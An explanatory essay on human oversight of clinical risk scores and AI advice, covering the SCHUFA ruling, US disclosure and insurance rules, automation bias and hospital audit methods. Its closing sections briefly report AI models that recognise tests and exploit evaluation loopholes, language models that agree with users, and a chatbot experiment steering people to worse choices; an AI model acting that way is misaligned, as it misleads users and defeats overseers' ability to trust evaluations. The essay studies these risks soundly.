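In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The company told her the score and described its methods in general terms, but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

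The case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. The article gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. If the only decision was the lender's refusal, and an employee made it, Article 22 might not have applied to anyone.

The court held that the score can itself be an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders almost always refused a loan when a consumer's score was too low. The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection, because the lender that made the decision could not explain the score, and SCHUFA, which could, claimed to have decided nothing.

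The effect of a score matters more than its label, and this part of the reasoning applies most easily to hospitals. If doctors refused a scarce treatment to nearly every patient below some predicted chance of survival, as in the imagined ECMO example, a patient could argue that the score had made the decision. Being refused treatment is at least as serious as being refused a loan. European data protection regulators had already taken the view that human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and makes more than a token gesture.

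But most alerts would be hard to bring under the ruling. Clinicians dismissed 62% of the TREWS alerts that they judged, whereas poor credit scores led lenders to refuse loans in almost all cases. An alert that leads to a bedside examination also affects the patient much less than a refusal of treatment, and a clinician usually decides on treatment separately afterwards. The gap that worried the judges is also narrower, because a hospital that both runs the score and treats the patient can't say that another company decided. It could say so if an outside firm calculated the score and kept its method secret.

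If Article 22 did apply to a hospital score, the hospital would face stricter conditions than a lender. A lender can use automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract. Decisions based on health data generally need safeguards and either the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The patient would also have a right to an explanation. In February 2025, the court held in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria that people can ask which procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data, and that giving them a complicated formula is not enough.

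The SCHUFA ruling has no force in the United States, so the patients suing over nH Predict can't rely on it. Their complaint is still closer to the SCHUFA case than most hospital alerts are, because they allege that a company treated a forecast as the decision while clinicians remained formally responsible.

### American rules on disclosure

The strongest American rule on telling clinicians about predictive tools is about to end. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic record systems, and hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), makers of certified systems that supply a predictive tool have had to give users 31 "source attributes" since January 2025. These include who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients,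 its known risks, the data behind it, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor it. Under the original rule, users had to be able to view a plain-language description directly, by clicking through or by following a link, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024).

On 26 October 2026, ONC issued HTI-5, a deregulatory rule that removes these disclosures, often called AI model cards (Pennic, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, 2026). Under the earlier proposal, makers would also no longer have to follow set risk-management practices for predictive tools (Covington, *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program*, 2026). The final rule takes effect 60 days after its publication on 28 October, with some parts following on 1 January 2027 (ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2026), so the duty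 to disclose formally remains until late December.

ONC justified its proposal to drop the model card requirement partly by a lack of evidence that the cards were useful in the clinic, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. That is plausible for bedside decisions, since a nurse responding to a sepsis alert is unlikely to open a page about training data. But the cards had been required for only about a year by then, which is little time to find out whether they help. They could also help the people who choose a model and set its threshold. Independent hospitals would be harmed most if suppliers stopped providing this information, because they test their models least.

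HTI-5 also fits poorly with the FDA's test, because one agency is ending a duty to describe a tool's data, validation and limits while the FDA recommends nearly the same description as a condition for exemption from device regulation. A maker who relies on the exemption still has a reason to publish the information. A maker whose software is a device must satisfy the FDA in other ways, and one the FDA has never challenged may publish very little.

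### Discrimination and insurance

The main American rule on discrimination through clinical tools is a 2024 regulation based on Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. It bars hospitals, other providers and insurers that receive federal funds from discriminating on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through their use of "patient care decision support tools", which include paper scores as well as software. Since 1 May 2025, these organizations have also had to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use any of those characteristics as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the regulation that concern gender identity, but the ruling did not affect the duty to check clinical tools.

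The duty to search for risky tools depends on the tools' inputs, which makes it easier to carry out but misses an important kind of error. The cost model that Obermeyer and colleagues studied disadvantaged Black patients without using race as an input, so a hospital could check every input on its list and never examine such a model. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but someone would first have to discover the problem. Age is an input to many scores, often for sound medical reasons, so hospitals may also have to examine many tools that use it harmlessly.

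For insurers, Medicare's rules come closest to addressing the nH Predict dispute. Since 2024, private Medicare Advantage plans have had to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances, and a suitably qualified health professional must review any denial made on medical grounds. In guidance from February 2024, the agency that runs Medicare gave an example that closely resembles nH Predict. A plan may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, but it may not end the care based on that prediction alone.

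The agency later proposed further rules to prevent discrimination in insurers' use of AI, but left them out of the annual regulation it completed in April 2025. In January 2026, the agency began its own six-state trial in traditional Medicare, in which companies use AI to help review requests for certain treatments. A clinician must make any decision to refuse payment, but the companies earn a share of the money that refusals save.

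Several states have gone further. Since January 2025, California has allowed only physicians or other qualified professionals to deny care as medically unnecessary, and Texas, Maryland and Nebraska have also passed limits on automated denials. An Arizona law that took effect in mid-2026 requires a medical director to review each such denial individually and exercise independent judgement. It is aimed at the kind of batch approval of denials alleged against Cigna. But federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage, so these laws do little to protect patients in the plans involved in the nH Predict case.

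A ban on using a forecast alone is easy to satisfy formally. Employees may know that managers expect stays to end within 1% of the forecast, but if they read the file before signing a denial, they have considered something besides the algorithm. To prove a breach, a patient would need evidence of how employees reached their decisions.

### The case against relying on human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, argues that such policies can do harm. Green examined 41 of them, mainly from Europe and North America. Some ban decisions made solely by a machine, some require that a human be free to depart from the output, and some require the human's contribution to be meaningful.

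Green first argues, on empirical grounds, that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask. They follow bad advice, override good advice and rarely tell the two apart well enough to improve on the algorithm. He then argues that requiring human oversight makes it easier to adopt tools that nobody could justify on their own merits, because an agency can defend a flawed tool by pointing out that a human checks it. When something goes wrong, the agency and the developer can blame the person who approved the output, although that person chose neither the tool nor their working conditions.

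A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish drew on accidents in aviation and nuclear power to argue that a human operator with little control over an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. A nurse could take the blame in this way for following a protocol to give fluids, or for declining to and turning out to be wrong. The mock jurors judged a radiologist more harshly for missing what an AI had found, which suggests that clinicians have some reason to worry.

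Green's first step is too pessimistic for some hospital scores. Clinicians using TREWS dismissed false alerts far more often than true ones. Many of Green's examples concern officials who decide from a file, often the same file the algorithm used, whereas a nurse can walk over to the patient. The argument is more convincing for outputs that clinicians can't check, such as a percentage on a screen or the absence of an alert.

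The second step applies most directly to the FDA's exemption, where the prospect of review by a clinician replaces review by a regulator. If clinicians do not review the basis of a recommendation, perhaps nobody outside the company has. The objection is weaker against the AI Act because Article 14 imposes only one of several duties. Developers of high-risk systems will also have to meet requirements on accuracy, data quality and risk management.

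### What a human decision-maker adds

One argument for giving a human the final say is that clinical decisions need discretion, and this argument does not depend on humans being more accurate. A rule or model can take account only of what its designers anticipated, and patients differ in ways that nobody anticipated. Adam Hart's patient, for example, had a dialysis catheter that the protocol did not allow for. Patients also disagree about which risks are worth taking. Two people with the same 10% chance of surviving a treatment may reasonably want different things, and a more accurate prediction would not settle which of them should have it.

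Another argument concerns contestability, the ability to challenge a decision and get it changed. Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) that people should have a right to challenge important decisions made by AI, because a challenge can expose errors and because it treats the person as owed an answer. A patient can ask a doctor for reasons, supply a missing fact and request a second opinion. The ability to challenge a decision matters in insurance too, since most appeals against Medicare Advantage denials succeed.

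Responsibility is the most disputed of the three benefits. Doctors have a professional duty to the patient and can lose their licence, which gives them a reason to care whether the decision is right. If nobody had the final say, the hospital could blame the vendor's model, and the vendor could blame how the hospital used it. But making one person responsible creates a good incentive only if that person can influence the result. Otherwise, the person becomes what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for an outcome they had little control over.

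*Humans in the Loop* (2023), by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, helps explain why the two sides often argue about different things. Lawmakers add a human to an automated process for many purposes, including correcting errors, giving reasons, protecting dignity and providing someone to hold liable, but the paper points out that they seldom specify which. A doctor who explains a decision kindly to a family may still be poor at spotting a miscalibrated score. Evidence of automation bias therefore undermines a law that depends on clinicians to catch errors, such as the FDA's exemption, much more than one that gives patients someone to appeal to.

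Green would require an institution to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that people can oversee it in the proposed way, followed by public review. Green does not propose removing humans from decisions. In hospitals, this would move the burden from the nurse who receives an alert to the managers who bought the software. But good evidence takes years to collect, and a hospital that had waited for it would have gone without the simple sepsis alert that seems to have saved lives in the SCREEN trial. The delay is easier to justify for a score that leads doctors to withhold treatment than for one that sends a nurse to look at a patient.

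## Which checks keep a clinician's judgement independent

A hospital that counts on clinicians to catch a score's errors needs checks that help them do it. A check can fail by leaving clinicians to follow wrong advice, but it can also fail by putting them off good advice. Let *w* be the share of recommendations that are wrong. Let *a* be the share of wrong recommendations that the check stops clinicians from following, and *b* the share of good ones that it makes them reject. If every mistake is equally serious, then:

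net gain = *w* × *a* − (1 − *w*) × *b*

Suppose a check prevents a mistake in 20% of cases where the recommendation is wrong and causes one in 3% of cases where it is right. If 300 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, the check prevents 60 mistakes and causes 21. If only 100 are wrong, it prevents 20 and causes 27, so the hospital would do better without it. In experiments on automation bias, the advice is usually wrong more than 30% of the time, so a check that helps there may do harm with a more accurate tool.

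### Who gives an opinion first

A clinician who has already reached a conclusion may be harder to mislead. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared physicians who saw an AI's opinion before giving their own with physicians who saw it afterwards. Seventy American physicians, nearly all internal medicine specialists, had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to act as a colleague. Twenty-seven saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, then gave the AI the case and their answers, which they could revise after reading its reply.

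| Everett and colleagues | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with their usual reference sources | 75% |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 3-point difference between consulting the AI before answering and consulting it afterwards could be due to chance (confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher, a difference less likely to be due to chance. The 75% comes from the first answers of physicians who later consulted the AI, so the rise to 82% includes any gain from just looking at the case again.

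These averages mostly show how much physicians gain from good advice, because the researchers did not insert any errors. Among the physicians who answered first, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 8%, which is some evidence of harm. The same comparison is impossible for the physicians who saw the AI first, because they never recorded an opinion of their own. Asking the clinician first gives a hospital a record of how often the advice turned a right answer into a wrong one, which is a good reason to do it even if average accuracy is no better.

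The physician's diagnoses also influenced the AI's. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had been given them and 3% when it had not. This sometimes happened even though the researchers had instructed it to disregard the physician's answers. A physician who takes such agreement as confirmation may only be getting their own opinion back. The remedy is to have the software produce its answer from the case alone, then compare that answer with the physician's. Epic's first sepsis model had a similar flaw, because it used clinicians' antibiotic orders to calculate the risk.

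Physicians spent about 11 minutes on each case in either order. On wards where the software recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes, staff could not write down an independent estimate for every patient, but a hospital could ask for one in a small random sample.

### Wording, warnings and forced reflection

Clinicians can be less swayed by a biased system when it describes a case instead of recommending an action. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-clinicians decided whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health crisis. Without advice, their decisions showed no racial or religious bias. When a biased system recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. Their decisions stayed unbiased when the same system only flagged a feature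 of the case.

The Utrecht anaesthetists' patients, however, had less nausea only after the software began to recommend a treatment along with the risk. A directive display, which recommends a treatment, therefore seems more useful when the advice is good. If the advice may be biased, an assistive display that shows only the risk seems safer, so a hospital needs to know how good its score is before choosing between them.

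Designers have also tried cognitive forcing, which makes people stop and think before they accept advice, for example by asking them to name a reason it might be wrong. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that this reduced overreliance on AI, but that people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others did. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome. Clinicians who already click through alerts without reading them would probably treat a compulsory question the same way.

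More recent results are less favourable to cognitive forcing. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 150 people talked to a chatbot that tried to steer their choices, for example towards a hotel that cost more and had worse ratings. They followed its steering 71.7% of the time without a warning and 53.7% of the time when a second program showed a warning they could dismiss. When they also had to write a reply to the warning, they followed the steering 63.0% of the time, which was not clearly different from having no warning. *AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues in which cognitive forcing failed to protect people from biased AI advice about mental health emergencies.

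The chatbot experiment measured how often people followed advice meant to mislead them, so it shows *a* but not *b*. A warning shown beside every recommendation might discourage people from following good advice as much as bad. To be useful, the warning has to appear mainly when the advice is wrong, but software that could reliably detect wrong advice could usually correct it. Everett and colleagues suggest that future systems display the AI's confidence, which likewise helps only if that confidence is lower when the AI is wrong.

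Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, warn against relying on clinicians' watchfulness to keep AI safe. BMJ Future Health (2026) similarly points out that relying on clinicians for oversight means assuming they can care for patients and reliably catch a complex system's errors at the same time. A hospital can ease this burden by checking how the score and the staff perform together.

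### Running the score silently before launch

In a silent run, the software calculates scores for real patients but shows them to nobody. The hospital then compares the scores with what happened to the patients. It can count how many alerts each ward would have received at the planned threshold, how many would have been correct, and how many would have come before a clinician acted. Mass General Brigham tested its locally trained sepsis model this way, and the SCREEN trial in Saudi Arabia began with a silent phase on all 45 wards.

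A silent run is also the best time to find out whether the score adds anything to the staff's own judgement. Nurses can record their own estimate for a sample of patients before any of them has seen the score, much as the triage nurses in Rome did. The hospital then learns, with little effort, whether their estimates are as accurate as the score. If the score is better, the hospital has evidence to show them.

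The main drawback is delay. A hospital with 1,000 encounters a month might need six months to collect enough sepsis cases to check calibration. If the alert works, some patients will suffer harm in those months that it could have prevented.

A silent run cannot show how clinicians will respond. The Yale kidney alert was almost never wrong, so it would have passed a silent run, but it did not help patients. Silent runs also work poorly for software that chooses which tests to order, because the record contains no results for tests that nobody ordered.

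### Withholding the score at random

A hospital can test how showing a score affects patients by calculating it for everyone but displaying it only for randomly chosen patients or on randomly chosen wards. Yale randomised individual patients, and the CONCERN trial randomised whole hospital units. Randomising by patient gives a more precise comparison, but a doctor who sees the score for some patients may also treat the others differently.

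Assigning whole wards avoids most of that problem but requires more patients, because patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes. The number needed grows by this factor:

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of patients per ward and *ρ* measures how alike patients in the same ward are, from 0 to 1. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 10% to 9%, researchers need about 13,500 patients in each group if they assign patients individually. If they assign whole wards of 200 patients, they need three times as many, even with a *ρ* of only 0.01. This helps explain why SCREEN and CONCERN each covered about 60,000 patients.

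Withholding scores from some wards can also reveal omission errors, which almost no other check can measure in ordinary care. The software still calculates scores on those wards, so a hospital can identify septic patients with low scores on every ward. If these patients wait longer for antibiotics on the wards that display scores than on those that don't, staff who see the scores are probably taking the absence of an alert as reassurance.

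Withholding an alert from patients in a trial raises a real ethical concern. If the alert lowers the death rate from 10% to 9%, withholding it from 13,500 patients leads to about 135 deaths it would have prevented. But researchers run the trial because they don't yet know whether the alert helps, and one that raised the death rate by the same amount would do far more damage if every hospital adopted it untested. A hospital that can't train all its wards at once loses little by choosing the order of training at random.

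Once a trial has shown a benefit, a hospital might keep withholding the score from one patient in ten so that it can retrain the model on records the score has not influenced. Estimating the score's effect with the same precision takes almost three times as many patients in total under this split as under an even one. Withholding the score is hard to defend when the alert saves lives, but easier when it only prompts a conversation or a routine visit.

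Randomly withholding the score shows its average effect, so it can miss harm to a small group of patients. It also can't detect a change that affects wards with and without the score equally. For example, if nurses who rotate between wards gradually lose the skill of spotting deterioration, care gets worse on both.

### Tracking treatment as well as outcomes

After launch, many hospitals check whether a score still predicts the outcome, but this can mislead them because treatment changes the outcome. They also need to record what clinicians did. For each prediction, the hospital would store the score, who saw it, the model version, the treatment and the outcome, and compare these across score ranges and patient groups. Angus, Khera and colleagues (2025) propose something similar in *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow*, their report on a meeting organised by the medical journal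 JAMA. According to Stanford Medicine (2025), they want health systems to track the effects of AI tools much as regulators track drugs already on the market.

Treatment usually changes before anyone can see a change in deaths. Suppose doctors sent 40% of older high-risk patients to intensive care before the risk score was introduced and 25% afterward. About 150 patients from each period would give an 80% chance of detecting this change. If deaths rose from 20% to 23% as a result, detecting the rise with the same probability would take about 2,900 patients from each period. In the imagined ECMO example, a report on treatment would show at once that no transplant patients were receiving ECMO.

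Obermeyer and colleagues found the cost model's racial bias by comparing groups this way. To repeat this kind of analysis, a hospital needs good data on both illness and spending, and statisticians to interpret it, which many independent hospitals lack. Even then, a change in treatment may have another cause, such as a new guideline or a shortage of beds. Tracking also cannot reveal an illness that nobody recorded.

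### Auditing acceptances as well as overrides

Many hospitals review the alerts clinicians reject. They have as much reason to review the advice clinicians accept, because a wrong recommendation usually does harm only if someone follows it.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports an audit of 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. Physicians reviewed 1,469 records from visits where a language model had commented on the clinician's notes. The model's advice matched local guidelines in 99% of cases, but the reviewers found an actively harmful recommendation in 115 records, and 67 of these recommendations (58%) appeared in the final notes.

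An audit limited to rejected advice would have suggested that clinicians were showing healthy independence, or even neglecting a useful tool, because they left their notes unchanged in 62% of visits. The tool may also have done more good than harm, because in 118 visits it helped clinicians remove a risk from their original notes. The actual audit did not follow patients, so nobody knows how these benefits and harms compare.

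For a sepsis score, reviewers would draw random samples of accepted alerts, overridden alerts and patients with no alert. They should judge what each patient needed before they see the score or the outcome, because otherwise the software could bias them too. At ten minutes a record, 1,469 records would take physicians about 245 hours. Reviewers also depend on what the staff wrote down. If a nurse never noted that a patient looked grey and confused, accepting a low score will seem reasonable.

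### Inserting known errors

Auditors have to wait for errors to occur, and may not recognise them. A hospital can learn more quickly by inserting errors itself and counting how many the staff catch. Airports test baggage screeners this way, occasionally adding the image of a weapon to the X-ray of an ordinary bag.

Hospitals have mostly used experiments to test whether clinicians catch AI errors. The mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues was one such test. In the Healthcare Innovation article *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*, health care safety researcher Raj Ratwani described a study in which 75% of the physicians missed an error in AI-written messages. He concluded that people are generally poor at this sort of vigilance, not that the physicians were careless.

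The safest way to test clinicians with a wrong score is to put it in a simulated record, because a wrong score for a real patient could lead to treatment. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested radiologists in training on invented breast imaging cases. It suggests that language models could write such cases cheaply, which would let hospitals see how their staff respond to risk scores before launching a scoring tool. Automation bias was much weaker among the more senior trainees, though only about 20 took part.

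The test should include correct advice too, or staff could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. It should also include patients who are clearly deteriorating but have a low risk score, to measure omission errors. A hospital should be careful about judging individuals this way, because a nurse who catches 12 of 20 errors has a catch rate of 60% but a confidence interval from 36% to 81%. Combined results for a whole ward are more reliable and less likely to make staff feel that the hospital is trying to trick them.

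Tests with inserted errors probably overestimate how well staff catch errors in normal work. AHRQ, the US agency for research on health care quality, warns of vigilance decrement, in which people pay less attention to a system that is rarely wrong and so miss its few mistakes. Staff who see six errors in an hour of testing will be more alert than staff who see one a month. Test designers can also insert only the kinds of error they have thought of. Before October 2015, for example, few hospitals would have thought to test what happens when a model loses every diagnosis code.

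### When the system is more accurate than the doctor

All these checks assume that a clinician's independent judgement is worth protecting. If software is much more accurate than doctors, every doctor who disagrees with it may be putting a patient at risk.

Microsoft published strong evidence for this objection in *Science* in October 2026 and presented it in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Its system, MAI-DxO, simulates a panel of experts that chooses questions for the patient and tests to order, then revises its diagnosis as results arrive, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). The researchers tested it on 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), which introduced the test, explains that another language model holds the facts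 of each case and reveals them only on request.

| Correct diagnoses | MAI-DxO | Physicians with reference sources | Physicians without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases | 83% | 36% | 22% |

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO scored 80% on more typical emergency cases, while physicians scored 47%. The advantage is not limited to simulations. In another study, published in *Science* in April 2026, a preview version of OpenAI's o1 outperformed physicians on the records of real emergency patients, using only what staff had written down, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) gives an example of what such a system might do. A patient's treatment for a blood clot in the lungs seems to be failing, and the AI finds signs of lupus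 in the records and correctly suggests that inflammation of the heart is the cause.

To see what a doctor could add, suppose that the doctor's mistakes on the very hard cases are unrelated to the AI's. Of 100 cases:

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 30 | 53 |
| AI wrong | 6 | 11 |

When the doctor and the AI disagree and one of them is right, it is the AI nine times out of ten. A doctor who always insisted on their own diagnosis would lose 47 correct answers per 100 cases. Overruling the AI in exactly the right cases would add at most 6, and fewer if the same cases are hard for both. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians working with the AI scored no higher than the AI alone.

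The objection is largely right on tasks like these, and a doctor should need a strong reason to overrule the software. But the doctor's own opinion is still useful for deciding when to check further. In this example, a hospital that ordered another test whenever the doctor and the software disagreed would catch some of the software's errors while keeping its correct answers. It would investigate about ten disagreements for each error the doctor had spotted, which is reasonable if the extra test is a blood test but not if it is a risky biopsy.

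A doctor adds more when they have information that the software lacks, as Adam Hart did at the bedside. Written cases remove this advantage because they give the doctor and the software the same facts. Doctors can also check the software's facts. One physician in the trial by Everett and colleagues noticed that the AI had described a patient as feverish, although the temperature in the case was 99.6°F, below the usual cut-off of 100.4°F.

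Microsoft's results are also weak evidence about scores on a ward. A published case has one correct diagnosis, while a patient's chance of deteriorating depends partly on what the staff do next. The physicians in the study worked alone, although hospitals usually give such difficult cases to specialists or teams. The scores that wards use are also far less impressive than MAI-DxO. Even Epic's revised sepsis model gave mostly false alerts, and the best points score in Rome only matched the triage nurses.

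A hospital should measure how often its staff are right when they disagree with its score, starting with the silent run. If the staff are usually wrong, it can reasonably make overrides harder, for example by asking for a second opinion. EconoTimes reports that Microsoft's next study will make a similar comparison, with patients at a Boston hospital talking to MAI-DxO while physicians assess them independently.

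### AI advisors outside medicine

Several of these checks can also work outside hospitals, now that people ask AI for advice on hiring, lending, law and public policy. A manager can write down a view before reading the AI's advice. An auditor can sample the advice that people accepted, and an employer can test staff with recommendations it knows to be wrong. Keeping the user's opinion from the AI until it has given its advice is just as important in these fields, because language models tend to agree with their users.

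The checks that measure outcomes depend much more on conditions found in hospitals, where a ward treats thousands of similar patients and staff usually know within days whether a patient developed sepsis. A bank also makes thousands of similar decisions, but it may wait years to see who repays a loan, and it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. A company that buys four other companies a year would need 50 years to collect 200 cases, the number suggested for a precise calibration curve. A government that asks an AI how to respond to a crisis has one case and no comparison group. For such decisions, reviewers can judge only whether the reasoning was sound given what people knew at the time.

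General-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, are also harder to test before launch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a good test result may not predict how a model will behave afterwards. A sepsis score cannot behave differently under test, because it applies the same formula to every patient. A silent run on real requests should be harder for a model to recognise than an artificial test. Inserted errors avoid the problem because they test the people using the model rather than the model itself.

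A sepsis score also has a single use, so a hospital can test it thoroughly. Developers can hardly test a general-purpose model for every use in every industry, as Bengio and colleagues point out, and fixing problems after launch disrupts the organisations that have come to depend on it. Much of the testing therefore falls to the organisation that takes the advice, which knows what its staff will use the model for. These problems are also a reason to keep some staff in practice without the AI, so that the organisation can switch it off if it has to.

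Bengio and colleagues also find little evidence on how well current AI risk management works in practice, partly because few organisations report incidents or monitor their systems. Hospitals have an advantage because they already record treatments and deaths for other reasons. An organisation can't tell later whether its staff exercised independent judgement unless it records what its AI advised, what its staff decided and what followed.
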